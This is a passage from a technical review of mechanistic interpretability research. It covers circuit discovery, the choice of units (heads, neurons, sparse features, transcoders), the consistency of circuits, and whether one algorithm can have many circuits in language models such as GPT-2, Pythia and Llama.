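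A description can exclude some networks and still hide an important difference. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht and colleagues (2026) studied how the language model Llama-3.1-8B answers questions about months, weekdays and hours. The model reuses its mechanism for ordinary decimal addition. One neuron with a period of ten responds in the same way to "seven months after June" and "seven hours after 06:00", because both involve 6 + 7. According to *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026), the mechanism uses circles with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100.

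Llama and a small network trained only to add modulo 12 can both be described as combining several frequencies. But Llama's frequencies come from decimal notation and stay the same across tasks, while the small network's depend on its modulus. Llama can therefore use one mechanism for months and weekdays, but it needs a further step to turn 13 into January. A description that omits these differences can't predict which other sums the model will get right. The account of Llama is also incomplete, since interchange interventions on the step that computes the sum succeed only about 60% of the time.

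A good grain should also group together only activations that later steps treat alike. "The network computes a + b" fails this test for the pizza algorithm. It groups 10 + 3 with 7 + 6, but on a single circle, swapping their activations changes the logits by a factor of almost four, because the logits also depend on the distance between the two numbers. With several circles the difference partly evens out and rarely affects the answer. An explanation of the answers alone can therefore omit the distance, but predicting which sums will fail when part of the network is damaged requires it.

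Whether two algorithms match can also depend on how we label their variables. Earlier work suggested that networks trained on modular multiplication use nearly every frequency and therefore run a different algorithm from networks that add. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) found that only a few frequencies remain after replacing each number with its discrete logarithm, the power to which one must raise a fixed number to obtain it. Modulo 7, with 3 as the fixed number, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³. To multiply 2 by 6, one adds the exponents to get 3⁵, which is 5. With these labels, the network multiplies by adding. An arbitrary relabelling could make almost any two algorithms match, but this one is informative because it makes the network's own frequencies simple, as the labels "mine" and "yours" did for the Othello network.

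These tests show why a claim that two networks run the "same algorithm" needs to state the level of detail at which they are compared, just as a description of a behaviour needs to state the set of inputs. The tests do not identify one correct level, and Sun and Toneva's proposal to compare models without interpreting them still requires choosing one.

### When the training data changes the algorithm

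The modular addition experiments varied the network's design while keeping the task the same. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (Gibson, Cui and Reddy, 2026) kept the design fixed and varied the training data. In-context learning is a model's ability to pick up a pattern from its input without changing its weights.

The networks were two-layer transformers trained on sequences from Markov chains, random processes in which the probability of each next state depends only on the current one. Each chain had ten states and its own table of probabilities. The number of chains in the training data, K, varied between networks.

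Suppose the input is A B A C A B A. One way to predict the next state is to count what followed A earlier. B followed it twice and C once, so B gets a probability of 2/3. This works for any chain. Another way is to work out which of the K training chains produced the sequence and use that chain's stored probabilities. This needs less input to predict well, but it fails on new chains. Each method also has a cruder version that uses the frequencies of single states instead of pairs.

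| Phase | What the network uses from the input | How it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| G₁ | Frequencies of single states | Gives each state its frequency in the input |
| G₂ | Frequencies of neighbouring pairs | Gives each state the frequency with which it followed the current state |
| M₁ | Frequencies of single states | Identifies the training chain and uses its stored probabilities |
| M₂ | Frequencies of neighbouring pairs | Identifies the training chain and uses its stored probabilities |

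Every network began in G₁. With fewer than about 94 chains, it went on to M₁ and then gradually to M₂. With more than about 94, it switched abruptly to G₂. With up to about 7,000 chains, it would eventually leave G₂ for M₂, and above that it would stay in G₂. The researchers extrapolated this second threshold because the change takes too much training to observe with so many chains.

G₂ and M₂ use different operations. G₂ relies on an induction head, whose second layer looks up what followed earlier occurrences of the current state. In M₂, the network encodes every neighbouring pair, averages the results over the whole sequence, and uses the average, called a task vector, to look up probabilities. When the researchers moved a task vector from one chain's sequence into another's, the network's predictions followed the first chain's probabilities.

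The lower threshold reflects a race during training between memorisation and the induction head. Among 64 networks trained on about 94 chains, some formed an induction head early and the rest never did. Slowing the induction head's learning roughly doubled the threshold, and giving the network the chain's identity, which speeds up memorisation, raised it about tenfold. The same design can therefore end up with either algorithm, depending on which starts to predict well first.

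At any level of detail fine enough to predict behaviour on new chains, G₂ and M₂ are different algorithms. But the operations in M₂ do not always lead to memorisation. A simplified network that could only encode pairs, average them and decode the result made predictions that approached those of G₂ when trained on enough chains, provided the task vector was large enough to hold all 100 transition probabilities. A two-layer transformer showed the same pattern when its second layer was constrained to attend equally to every position.

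An induction head and a task vector can compute the same function, even on chains that neither network has seen. They are still different programs in RASP, because an induction head has to `select` positions by their content, while a task vector only needs an average over all positions. Making the second layer attend equally to every position disables the induction head but not the task vector.

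## Components: which parts of the network to count

Any account of implementation depends on how researchers divide the network into components. The indirect-object circuit consists of attention heads because Wang and colleagues searched for heads. A search among neurons, or among directions inside a head, would give a different circuit for the same behaviour.

| Unit | What it is | Advantage | Drawback |
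|---|---|---|---|
| Attention head or MLP block | A part that the architecture defines | Few enough to test one at a time | One unit may do several unrelated jobs |
| Neuron | A single number inside an MLP block | Finer, and still part of the network itself | Very numerous, and absent from attention heads |
| Direction inside a head | One term of the head's weight matrix | Can separate the jobs of one head | The network may not divide its work along these directions |
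| Learned feature | A direction that a second model finds in the activations | Often easy to describe in words | An approximation that depends on the second model |
| Parameter component | A part of the weights, found by training | The parts add up to the network's own weights | Depends on the training objective |

### Inside attention heads

Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google, has 208 heads and 26 MLP blocks, so a researcher can patch each of them in turn. But a whole head may be too coarse a unit. Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025), in *Beyond Components*, split the heads of GPT-2 small using singular value decomposition, which writes a matrix as a sum of simple terms:

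W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each term measures how much of the incoming vector lies along the direction vₖ, scales the result by σₖ, and adds that much of uₖ to the residual stream. A head in GPT-2 small has about 64 terms. The researchers trained a weight between 0 and 1 for each term to preserve the model's original predictions while using few terms. On the indirect-object task, about 9% of the terms remained, with 70% accuracy compared with 79% for the full model.

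They then looked at what the terms in head 9.6, one of the name movers, respond to. One term separates names from action words such as "went" and "gave". Another responds to names, often more strongly at the first mention, and a third responds almost entirely to the first token of the text. The label "name mover" describes only some of what these terms respond to.

The directions in a singular value decomposition are always perpendicular, but a network need not divide its work along perpendicular directions. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that they have no formal justification for treating each direction as a separate subroutine. They did confirm one case by intervening on a pronoun task, where changing the activation along one direction switched the model between "he" and "she".

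Parameter decomposition also splits the weights, but it learns the parts. It trains a set of simple matrices to add up to the original weights, with only a few of them needed on any one input. A matrix that the network needs when, and only when, it copies a name would be a good candidate for the component that does the copying. The method can divide both attention and MLP weights into the same kind of unit, but how finely it divides them depends partly on the training objective.

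### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

MLP blocks divide naturally into neurons, which early interpretability research used as its units. Some neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several apparently unrelated things. A well-known example is a neuron in the image model InceptionV1 that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

The usual explanation for polysemanticity was superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a direction across many neurons. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that the two are distinct, since polysemanticity is an observation about neurons and can have other causes.

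A vector with two coordinates can hold three concepts in this way. Suppose the direction for dogs is (1, 0), for boats (−0.5, 0.87) and for music (−0.5, −0.87). To measure a concept, a later layer multiplies the vector by that concept's direction, coordinate by coordinate, and adds the results. If the text is only about dogs, this gives 1 for dogs and −0.5 for the other two, so the layer can ignore anything negative. The second coordinate on its own is ambiguous, because it is positive for boats and negative for music. This works as long as few concepts occur together. If all three occur at once, their directions cancel to (0, 0).

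### Why a learned dictionary is not unique

A sparse autoencoder tries to recover such directions from the activations. It turns an activation vector h into a longer list of feature activations f, most of them zero, and then rebuilds h as Df. The columns of D are the features' directions, each of length one, and together they form the dictionary. Training typically minimises a sum such as

‖h − Df‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …),

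where the first term penalises errors in the reconstruction and the second penalises heavy use of features.

In the example, an autoencoder with three features could find dogs, boats and music. But suppose that dogs and boats nearly always occur together. Their directions add up to (0.5, 0.87), which also has length one. Rebuilding this sum from separate features for dogs and boats takes a total activation of 2, while a single "dogs with boats" feature takes 1. The penalty is therefore lower with the combined feature, even if later layers use the two concepts separately. A larger dictionary may also have room to split "dogs" into breeds.

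Hu and colleagues cite research showing that these features are not the only way to decompose a model's activity. They also cite a 2026 study of independently trained autoencoders, in which individual features were unstable but the subspaces they occupied were reproducible. A claim about a subspace is therefore safer than a claim about one feature.

### Transcoders and attribution graphs

A sparse autoencoder describes the activations at one point in the network, but not how an MLP block computed them. A transcoder takes the block's input and predicts its output through a similar layer of sparse features, so it can replace the block.

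In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) at the AI company Anthropic used transcoders to build a replacement for an 18-layer language model. They kept the attention heads and replaced the MLP blocks with up to 10 million features. Each feature takes its input at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. The largest replacement chose the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test used only prompts that the original got right with less than 80% confidence, which excluded the easiest cases.

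To study a single prompt, they bring the replacement closer to the original in two ways. They add error terms for whatever the features failed to reconstruct, and they freeze the attention weights at their original values. Each feature's input is then a sum of separate contributions. The contribution of feature s to feature t is

A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t),

where a(s) is the activation of s and w(s→t) is the strength of the connection. An attribution graph shows these contributions as edges, usually after the researchers have removed the least influential parts.

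For example, the model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph has three main paths, starting from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". On each path, features for the word strengthen features that promote its first letter in the right position, which in turn strengthen "DAG". Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the same method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic was then offering to customers.

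The error terms guarantee that the replacement model reproduces the original's output on the chosen prompt exactly, so the match is no evidence that the two models compute it in the same way. Ameisen and colleagues therefore made the same change to the activations in both models and compared the effects. One layer later, the cosine similarity between the effects was about 0.8, where 1 would mean the same direction, and the differences grew over the following layers. For pairs of features, the influence estimated from the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of knocking out the earlier feature in the original model. The graphs are useful for generating hypotheses, but each hypothesis still needs to be tested on the original model.

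Some errors come from the design of the replacement model. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a version with a separate transcoder for each layer has features for Copenhagen and Denmark that strengthen each other over several layers. The cross-layer version merges the repeated features, so its graph doesn't show this mutual strengthening. If it does happen in the original model, the graph leaves out part of the computation, even though the cross-layer version reaches the right answer.

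Freezing attention causes a larger omission. In "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the next word should be "Sally". The graph connects the earlier "Sally" directly to the output, but it does not show why the model attended to that word. The model did so because the word before "Sally" matches the current word, "Aunt", and this matching operation defines an induction head. Such a graph would also miss the central step of the indirect-object circuit, in which one group of heads changes where another group attends.

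Error terms can hide the computation too. When Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a scrambled-spelling request for malware, the model refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so the researchers could not trace what led to the refusal.

### Consistency and specificity

If a circuit describes how a model does a task, most of its components should recur across examples of that task and differ from the components for unrelated tasks. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, tested both properties in five models with two to four billion parameters (two versions each of Gemma 2 and Llama 3.2, and one Qwen3 model). The six tasks were addition, Boolean logic, indirect objects, multiple-choice questions about colours, and two sets of school science questions, one easy and one hard.

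For each of 1,000 examples per task, they scored every unit by its estimated contribution to the answer and kept the top 10% as that example's circuit. The task's circuit consists of the units that appear in at least half of the example circuits. They did this once with attention heads and whole MLP blocks as the units and once with neurons. They used two scoring methods, attribution patching and relevance patching, which both estimate the effect of patching without patching each unit separately.

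Consistency is how much of each example's circuit belongs to the task's circuit. Specificity was measured by knocking out a task's own circuit, then the circuits of the other five tasks, and comparing the average losses in accuracy. In each cell, the first figure is for attribution patching and the second for relevance patching.

| | Heads and MLP blocks | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Share of an example's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit (median) | 88.6%, 78.4% | 3.9%, 4.5% |
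| Extra loss from knocking out the task's own circuit (percentage points) | 0.7, 5.4 | 29.4, 26.8 |

Circuits of heads and blocks are consistent but barely specific. Knocking one out usually hurts performance on its task more than knocking out a random set of the same size and composition, but knocking out another task's circuit does nearly as much damage. Neuron circuits are specific but inconsistent. The one exception is the neuron circuit for indirect objects, since knocking it out did not reduce accuracy on that task.

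MLP blocks account for much of the overlap. In the two Gemma models, more than 93% of the components that attribution patching selected were MLP blocks. A circuit with a tenth of Gemma 2 2B's 234 components has about 23, and the model has only 26 MLP blocks, so a typical circuit contains most of the MLP blocks. Removing that many would probably damage performance on any task. Addition was a partial exception. When Li and Subramani compared circuits in pairs and knocked out only the components exclusive to addition, the models lost 95% of their accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks.

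The low consistency of neuron circuits may partly reflect differences between the examples. A neuron that responds to "Mary" can help with an indirect-object prompt only if the prompt contains that name. The network could perform the same operations on each prompt while using different neurons for details such as names, and a list of recurring neurons would not show this.

In Gemma 2 2B, circuits of learned sparse-autoencoder features were about as specific as neuron circuits and only slightly more consistent. The components in a circuit also depended heavily on the scoring method. For heads and blocks, the two methods' circuits for the same task shared only 23% of their combined components, while attribution patching's circuits for two different tasks shared 56% on average.

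### The return to neurons

Several studies from 2026 argue that researchers gave up on neurons too early. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that circuits built from MLP neurons are as sparse as those built from autoencoder features. On a test of subject–verb agreement, about 100 neurons were enough to control the model's behaviour.

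In October, Cammarata went further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, arguing that superposition was the wrong explanation for the classic examples. InceptionV1's last layer had almost no easily interpretable neurons. With a changed architecture but the same size and training data, 99–100% of that layer's neurons were easy to interpret.

Cammarata suggests that many neurons seem polysemantic because they grow outwards from one concept during training. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Cammarata treats a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate poles, and estimates that in the language model Qwen3-32B about 90% of poles have one main job and about 7% have two related jobs. These figures are preliminary and depend on how many weak activations one includes and on what counts as one job.

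In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested whether a language model could use a neuron's description to tell text that activates the neuron from random text. It did so with 95% accuracy. The researchers also studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model that sends each token to a few of its many small MLP blocks, called experts. Setting the weakest 92.2% of its neuron activations to zero raised its prediction loss by only 2.9%. They still found some neurons that are truly polysemantic.

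Other evidence comes from what neurons contribute instead of what activates them. A neuron adds a fixed vector, multiplied by its activation, to the residual stream. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, Anthropic, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B that is active for both John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and John, the author of the fourth Gospel. The two inputs are unrelated, but the neuron's contribution is the same because they share the name John. In the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

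If neurons are good units, researchers can build circuits from them without training a second model or including error terms. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap found that neurons were about as good as trained methods at steering a model's behaviour, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples at detecting harmful text.

The number of neurons is still a problem. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need per token if their loss is allowed to rise by 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. A researcher who can describe each of these neurons still has to work out how they combine. Li and Subramani also found that neuron circuits varied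 greatly between examples, and clear descriptions of single neurons would not reduce that variation.

MLP neurons also don't explain where attention heads attend. Dan Balsam, chief technology officer of Goodfire, where Cammarata and Tigges work, expects researchers to need several kinds of unit. According to Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, Balsam favours multidimensional subspaces for the residual stream and parameter decomposition for attention, and considers MLP blocks fairly tractable already.

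### What a knockout can show

Hu and colleagues distinguish three claims about components, whatever unit is used: that a component matters for a behaviour, that it has a particular role, and that several roles depend on one another in a particular way.

Suppose a network's logit difference between "Mary" and "John" is A × B. Component A is 1 when "Mary" is right and −1 when "John" is right. Component B is 3 on every prompt. "Mary" is right on the target prompt, and "John" is right on the source prompt.

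| Intervention on the target prompt | Logit difference |
|---|---|
| None | 3 |
| Set A to zero | 0 |
| Set B to zero | 0 |
| Copy A from the source prompt | −3 |
| Copy B from the source prompt | 3 |

Knocking out either component removes the model's preference completely, so both matter, but the identical results don't distinguish their roles. Copying distinguishes them because only A carries information about which name is right. B sets the size of the difference and would do the same for any pair of names.

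Real circuits may contain components like B. In Llama-3.2-3B, Li and Subramani found 17 components that belong to the circuits for all six tasks. One is a head in layer 4 that sends 7.9 times as much attention to the marker at the start of the text as to the prompt. Its place in the addition circuit is therefore poor evidence that it does addition. Knockouts can also understate a component's importance, as with the name movers and their backups.

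The third claim needs interventions on more than one component. Hu and colleagues give an example from mice. A region on each side of the mouse brain holds activity that predicts the animal's next movement. Each side might maintain this activity alone, or the two might depend on each other. When researchers briefly silenced one side, its activity soon returned to the right pattern, but when they silenced both, it did not return before the animal had to move. Either side can therefore maintain the activity and restore it in the other, which silencing one side alone would not have shown.

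## One algorithm, many implementations

Systems made of different parts can carry out the same process, as when one cash register adds with gears and another with transistors. Philosophers call this multiple realisability. Biologists call it degeneracy when structurally different parts of an organism perform the same function. Researchers have looked for examples in neural networks over the course of training, between models, and inside a single model, where two circuits may each do the whole task.

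### Why one algorithm can have many circuits

Many units in a network are interchangeable. The heads in a layer all receive the same vectors and add their outputs to the same residual stream, so the 12 heads in one layer of GPT-2 small can be arranged in any of 12! = 479,001,600 orders without changing the function computed. Sun and Toneva mention that one can similarly write a hidden vector in different coordinates and change the components that use it to match. Such changes only relabel the parts, but they mean that we can't infer a head's role in one model from the role of the head with the same number in another.

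When a network has redundant paths, the circuit researchers find can depend on the order in which they test those paths. Suppose either of two paths is enough to produce the right answer. If the first path is tested first, removing it has no effect, so it is discarded and the second becomes indispensable. Testing the second path first leaves only the first. Both searches return a working circuit, but the two circuits have nothing in common. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) cite an example in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*. While the language model Llama-2 7B reasons step by step, several paths write the answer to the residual stream at once, each drawing on a different part of the text.

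Self-repair looks similar but happens only after damage. When researchers knock out an important attention head, other heads may contribute more, as the backup name movers do in GPT-2 small. McGrath and colleagues named this the hydra effect in 2023.

Superposition adds a further reason, because the answer depends on the sum of many contributions to the same vectors. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) turn this into a counting argument in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*. For example, suppose a network has 40 connections, a circuit keeps 10 of them, and each connection adds a fixed amount to the logit difference. There are 847,660,528 such circuits. If all their totals lie between −10 and 10, and we divide this range into 2,000 steps of 0.01, at least 423,831 circuits must fall in the same step, so their logit differences are within 0.01 of each other. When a step contains enough circuits, two of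 them must also have few connections in common.

Each additional score that has to match multiplies the number of steps by 2,000, so with three scores a match is no longer guaranteed in this small network. GPT-2 small has about 32,500 connections between its components, which allow far more circuits. But two circuits that agree with each other need not agree with the full model. The proof assumes that removing connections changes the model's scores too little to affect its answer, which is false for most subgraphs. The argument makes alternative circuits plausible, but only experiments can show that a model has them.

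### Heads that change roles during training

*LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) studied the Pythia models, which were all trained on the same 300 billion tokens and each have 154 saved versions from different points in training. For models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, the researchers searched each saved version for the smallest circuit that kept at least 80% of the model's performance on each of four tasks, including indirect object identification.

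Individual heads gained and lost roles during training. In Pythia-160M, head 4.6 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one at about 30 billion. Head 5.9, which predicted the next item in a sequence, such as "12" after "11", lost this ability towards the end of training, just as head 11.0 was gaining it. The model's performance on the tasks hardly changed.

To find out whether the algorithm had changed, Tigges and colleagues first worked out the indirect-object circuit of the fully trained Pythia-160M. It has three steps. Induction heads send information to the S-inhibition heads, these direct the name movers, and the name movers produce the answer together with copy-suppression heads, which lower the score of a token that appeared earlier. For each step, the researchers used path patching to calculate

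score = (effect of knocking out the proposed heads) / (effect of knocking out all heads that could affect the same receiver).

For the middle step, the numerator is the fall in the logit difference when the name movers lose the input from the S-inhibition heads. The denominator is the fall when the name movers lose the input from every earlier head. A score of 100% would mean the S-inhibition heads account for the whole effect.

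The researchers chose the heads again at each saved version they tested, in models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters. The scores were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the name movers and copy-suppression heads. The scores did not shift sharply when heads exchanged roles. This is good evidence that the same kinds of head stayed connected in the same way. It is weaker evidence about the operations, because a head counted only if it had already passed a test for its role. When a score is just above 50%, other heads could also be doing something different.

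The circuits differed across model sizes. Pythia-160M has no duplicate-token heads in its circuit, but the larger models do. Larger models also tended to have larger circuits. On the indirect-object task, the correlation between model size and the number of components was 0.72. The study covered only simple tasks and one family of models, and Tigges and colleagues expect harder tasks may allow a wider range of algorithms.

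Whether Pythia and GPT-2 small use the same algorithm depends on how much detail the description of the algorithm includes. In GPT-2 small, the negative name movers work against the right answer. In Pythia, both names are already strong predictions when the copy-suppression heads act, and these heads help by lowering the score of the name that occurs more often. "Find the repeated name and steer away from it" describes both models, but a description that includes what the copy-suppression heads contribute would not fit both.

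### Comparing models without describing the algorithm

Sun and Toneva propose a test that doesn't require writing down the algorithm first. In their terms, a network implements an interpretation if the interpretation is an accurate abstraction of the network under one of the permitted alignment maps. Two interpretations are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. The distance between their two sets of implementations is the furthest that any implementation in either set lies from its nearest neighbour in the other.

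Nobody can list every implementation of an interpretation, so the test generates a sample from the models themselves. For two models, h₁ and h₂, it works as follows:

1. Identify the components of each model that do not affect its performance on the task.
2. Alter some of these components to make variants of each model. The variants should still run the original algorithm.
3. Run the models and variants on the same inputs and record their hidden activations. The distance between two networks is the error that remains after finding the best linear map from each one's activations to the other's.
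4. Add 1 to the total, s, if h₁ is at least as close to its own variant as to h₂. Do the same for h₂, its variant and h₁.
5. After n rounds, calculate the congruity, 1 − |s/n − 1|.

If each model is always closer to its own variant, s is 2n and the congruity is 0. If the activations do not distinguish the two models, the variant is closer about half the time, so s is about n and the congruity is about 1. For example, if the variant is closer in 13 of the 20 comparisons from ten rounds, the congruity is 0.7.

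Sun and Toneva first tried this on networks whose algorithms they knew. The task was to decide whether a list of ten numbers contained each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms for it in RASP, four that sort the list and two that count to find duplicates. They turned each algorithm into a transformer and made 100 variants of it with different architectures and weights. All 600 networks were at least 96% accurate.

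Congruity was high between networks with the same algorithm and low between networks with different algorithms. It averaged 0.43 among sorting algorithms but only 0.01 between sorting and counting, so the measure also reflects similarity between different algorithms.

They then compared two sizes of GPT-2 with Pythia models on indirect objects, using ten variants of each model and 200 sentences. The average congruity was 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them, which agrees with the circuits earlier researchers had found. Two pairs fit the pattern less well, since Pythia-160M was unexpectedly close to GPT-2 medium and Pythia-410M to GPT-2 small.

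The results for language models are less convincing than those for the hand-written algorithms. Models in the same family share their training data and most of their design, which could make their activations similar even if their algorithms differed. GPT-2's prediction of ordinary next tokens also had a congruity of 0.48 with its identification of parts of speech, although these seem to be very different tasks. The score was higher for closing brackets and sentence endings, as Sun and Toneva had expected, but a baseline of 0.48 makes middling scores hard to interpret.

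The choice of variants also determines what the test compares. If the variants keep only a model's outputs the same, any two models that give the same answers have the same implementations. Sun and Toneva measure how much implementations can differ with interpretive compression, the greatest distance between two implementations of one interpretation. This distance grows as an interpretation leaves out more, which makes similar activations weaker evidence that two interpretations are equivalent.

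### Two circuits with few shared connections

Chen and colleagues looked for different circuits inside one model, GPT-2 small. They used DiscoGP, a search method that gives each connection a trainable number determining whether to keep it. The model's own weights stay fixed, and removed connections contribute zero. The search minimises

L = L(fidelity) + λ₁L(sparsity) + λ₂L(completeness) + λ₃L(overlap).

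The fidelity term penalises wrong answers, and the sparsity term penalises keeping many connections. *Sparse Weight and Edge Circuit Discovery in Transformer-based Acoustic Models* (2026) explains that the completeness term makes the search favour circuits whose removal leaves a network that does poorly. Chen and colleagues added the overlap term, which penalises any connection already in an earlier circuit. The λs set the relative weight of the penalties.

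On the indirect-object task, the search found these two circuits:

| | Circuit A | Circuit B |
|---|---|---|
| Connections kept | 1,158 (3.56%) | 1,289 (3.97%) |
| Accuracy of the circuit alone | 100% | 100% |
| Accuracy of the rest of the network | 46.2% | 45.8% |

An answer counts as right if the recipient's name has a higher probability than the other name, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The circuits share 96 connections, or 4.1% of the 2,351 that appear in either circuit. Two random sets of the same sizes would share about 46. Their components overlap much more, at 64.2%, so A and B mostly connect the same heads and MLP blocks in different ways.

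Without the overlap penalty, the circuits found by two searches from different random starting points shared 18.5% of their connections. The penalty therefore exaggerates how much circuits from ordinary searches differ, though they still differ considerably. In 20 searches with the penalty, only 11 connections appeared in every circuit.

These 11 connections were more than 90% accurate by themselves. Chen and colleagues searched among them for the smallest set that still worked, and found a chain of three connections that was 86.7% accurate. The chain runs from the input to the first MLP block, then to the values of head 10.7, and then to the output.

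They argue that even this small core is not essential. With the three connections forbidden, the search failed to find a good circuit for the whole task, but it succeeded when they split the prompts by which name came first and searched each group separately. This fits Franco and colleagues' finding that GPT-2 small's circuits form two clusters, also divided by which name comes first.

Removing any one of the connections from the full model left accuracy above 99%, but removing any two reduced it to about 31%. It is unclear why a second break should do so much damage, since the connections form a single chain and removing one already breaks it.

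### Seventy-five circuits for copying

Makou and colleagues reached a different conclusion from a similar observation. They asked whether a model uses different circuits for common and rare words on the same task. In a shortened version of the task, the model sees A B C D, then some unrelated words, then A B C, and has to predict D. Four conditions each drew words from a different frequency band, and a fifth sampled all four bands in proportion to each word's frequency in the training data. Three sets of prompts per condition and five Pythia models gave 75 circuits.

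The search used ACDC, which starts from the whole network and tests one connection at a time. It replaces the value the connection carries with the value from a prompt in which the repeated words are random. If the model's probabilities for the next token barely change, it removes the connection.

The circuits looked specialised. In the four larger models, circuits for rarer words had more connections, and circuits from the same band overlapped slightly more than circuits from different bands. To test whether these differences affected performance, Makou and colleagues ran each circuit on prompts from the other bands.

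| Model | Overlap between circuits from different bands | Accuracy on the circuit's own band | Accuracy on other bands | Share of accuracy kept by connections found in all five conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 76% | 42% | 39% | 71% |
| Pythia-160M | 56% | 92% | 90% | 67% |
| Pythia-410M | 43% | 96% | 95% | 53% |
| Pythia-1B | 47% | 93% | 90% | 45% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 37% | 88% | 86% | 14% |

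The averages combine two directions of transfer that differed in accuracy. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits for rarer words were 92.1% accurate on more common words, but circuits for more common words were only 71.7% accurate on rarer ones. The researchers attribute this gap to the larger size of the circuits for rarer words. The gap did not appear in a second task, subject–verb agreement, where circuits for rarer words were not consistently larger.

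In a more specific test, the researchers took the connections that seemed to belong to one band, added them to the connections common to all five conditions, and measured the gain in accuracy. In Pythia-1.4B, the gain averaged 75.6 percentage points on the band the connections came from and 73.3 points on the others. Adding the same number of random connections raised accuracy by only 1 point. In the other models, the gain on other bands was 81% to 96% as large as the gain on the original band, so the seemingly band-specific connections helped with every kind of word.

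The connections found in all five conditions are not enough to do the task in the larger models (last column of the table). But Makou and colleagues found that connections present in at least three conditions recovered 99% or more of the missing accuracy in every model above 70 million parameters. Requiring a connection to appear in every circuit is too strict, because chance differences between searches can exclude a useful connection from some circuits. The connections common to all conditions included most of the induction heads, as expected for a copying task.

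They also swapped activations at the last position between prompts from different bands. In the four larger models, the output followed the source prompt's answer at least 94% of the time, whether or not the bands matched. This supports a shared representation, but it is weak evidence about the earlier steps, because the swaps worked best in late layers, where the vector may already contain the answer.

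### A control with two known mechanisms

Transfer between circuits would mean little if the method could not detect two mechanisms when they existed. Makou and colleagues therefore trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules, and a cue at the start of the prompt determined which rule applied. Under the first rule, the network had to copy the token that had followed an earlier occurrence of the prompt's last token. Under the second, it had to ignore the prompt and answer from a table memorised in training.

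Seven networks learned both rules. In six of them, knocking out attention heads in the later layers impaired copying but not the memorised answers, and knocking out MLP blocks in the same layers did the reverse. These six networks clearly used different components for the two rules, so the researchers ran the full search on them.

Circuits for the same rule shared 79% of their connections, and each worked almost perfectly on the other's prompts. Circuits for different rules shared 21%, and the connections specific to one rule did not help with the other. The method can therefore detect separate mechanisms, at least when one relies on attention and the other on MLP blocks. Two mechanisms that use many of the same heads would be harder to tell apart.

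### Which connections a test keeps

Makou and colleagues also found that the usual way of testing a circuit can make it look better than it is. If a circuit includes two of the thirty connections that leave a head, an edge-level test keeps only those two, while a source-level test keeps all thirty because the head belongs to the circuit.

For the connections common to all five conditions, the source-level test gave an accuracy 22 percentage points higher than the edge-level test in Pythia-70M and 85 points higher in Pythia-1.4B. In the largest model, a set of connections that fails almost completely by itself appears nearly perfect under the source-level test. A high source-level score can support a claim that certain heads are sufficient, but not a claim about how they are connected. Two studies can disagree about whether a circuit is unique simply because one compares heads and the other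 compares connections.

### Several mechanisms or one computation

Chen and colleagues conclude that several mechanisms for one task coexist in a model and are all active in normal operation. Makou and colleagues give three possible reasons for finding different circuits: the search may be unstable, one computation may contain several subgraphs that pass the tests, or the model may have independent pathways. Their results support the first two, and they consider the third possible but unproven.

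Removing circuit A reduces accuracy to about the level of guessing, even though 93% of circuit B's connections remain. The two circuits therefore do not behave like independent pathways. Either the 96 shared connections are crucial, or the rest of the network interferes with what remains of B.

A simple sum can produce the same pattern. Suppose three connections contribute p = 2, q = 2 and r = −3 to the logit difference between "Mary" and "John".

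| Connections kept | Logit difference | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| p, q and r | 1 | Mary |
| p only | 2 | Mary |
| q only | 2 | Mary |
| q and r | −1 | John |
| p and r | −1 | John |

Both p and q give the right answer alone, and the network fails if either is removed. They share no connections and pass the same tests as A and B. But the intact network performs only one computation, in which p and q together outweigh r.

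The search method is poorly suited to finding independent pathways. If a model had two, removing one would leave the other working, so the completeness term would penalise a circuit that contained only one and favour a circuit that contained both. To show that the pathways are independent, researchers would have to find that the model still works after they remove either one alone but fails after they remove both, as in the experiment on the two sides of the mouse brain.

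### Whether the search creates the circuit

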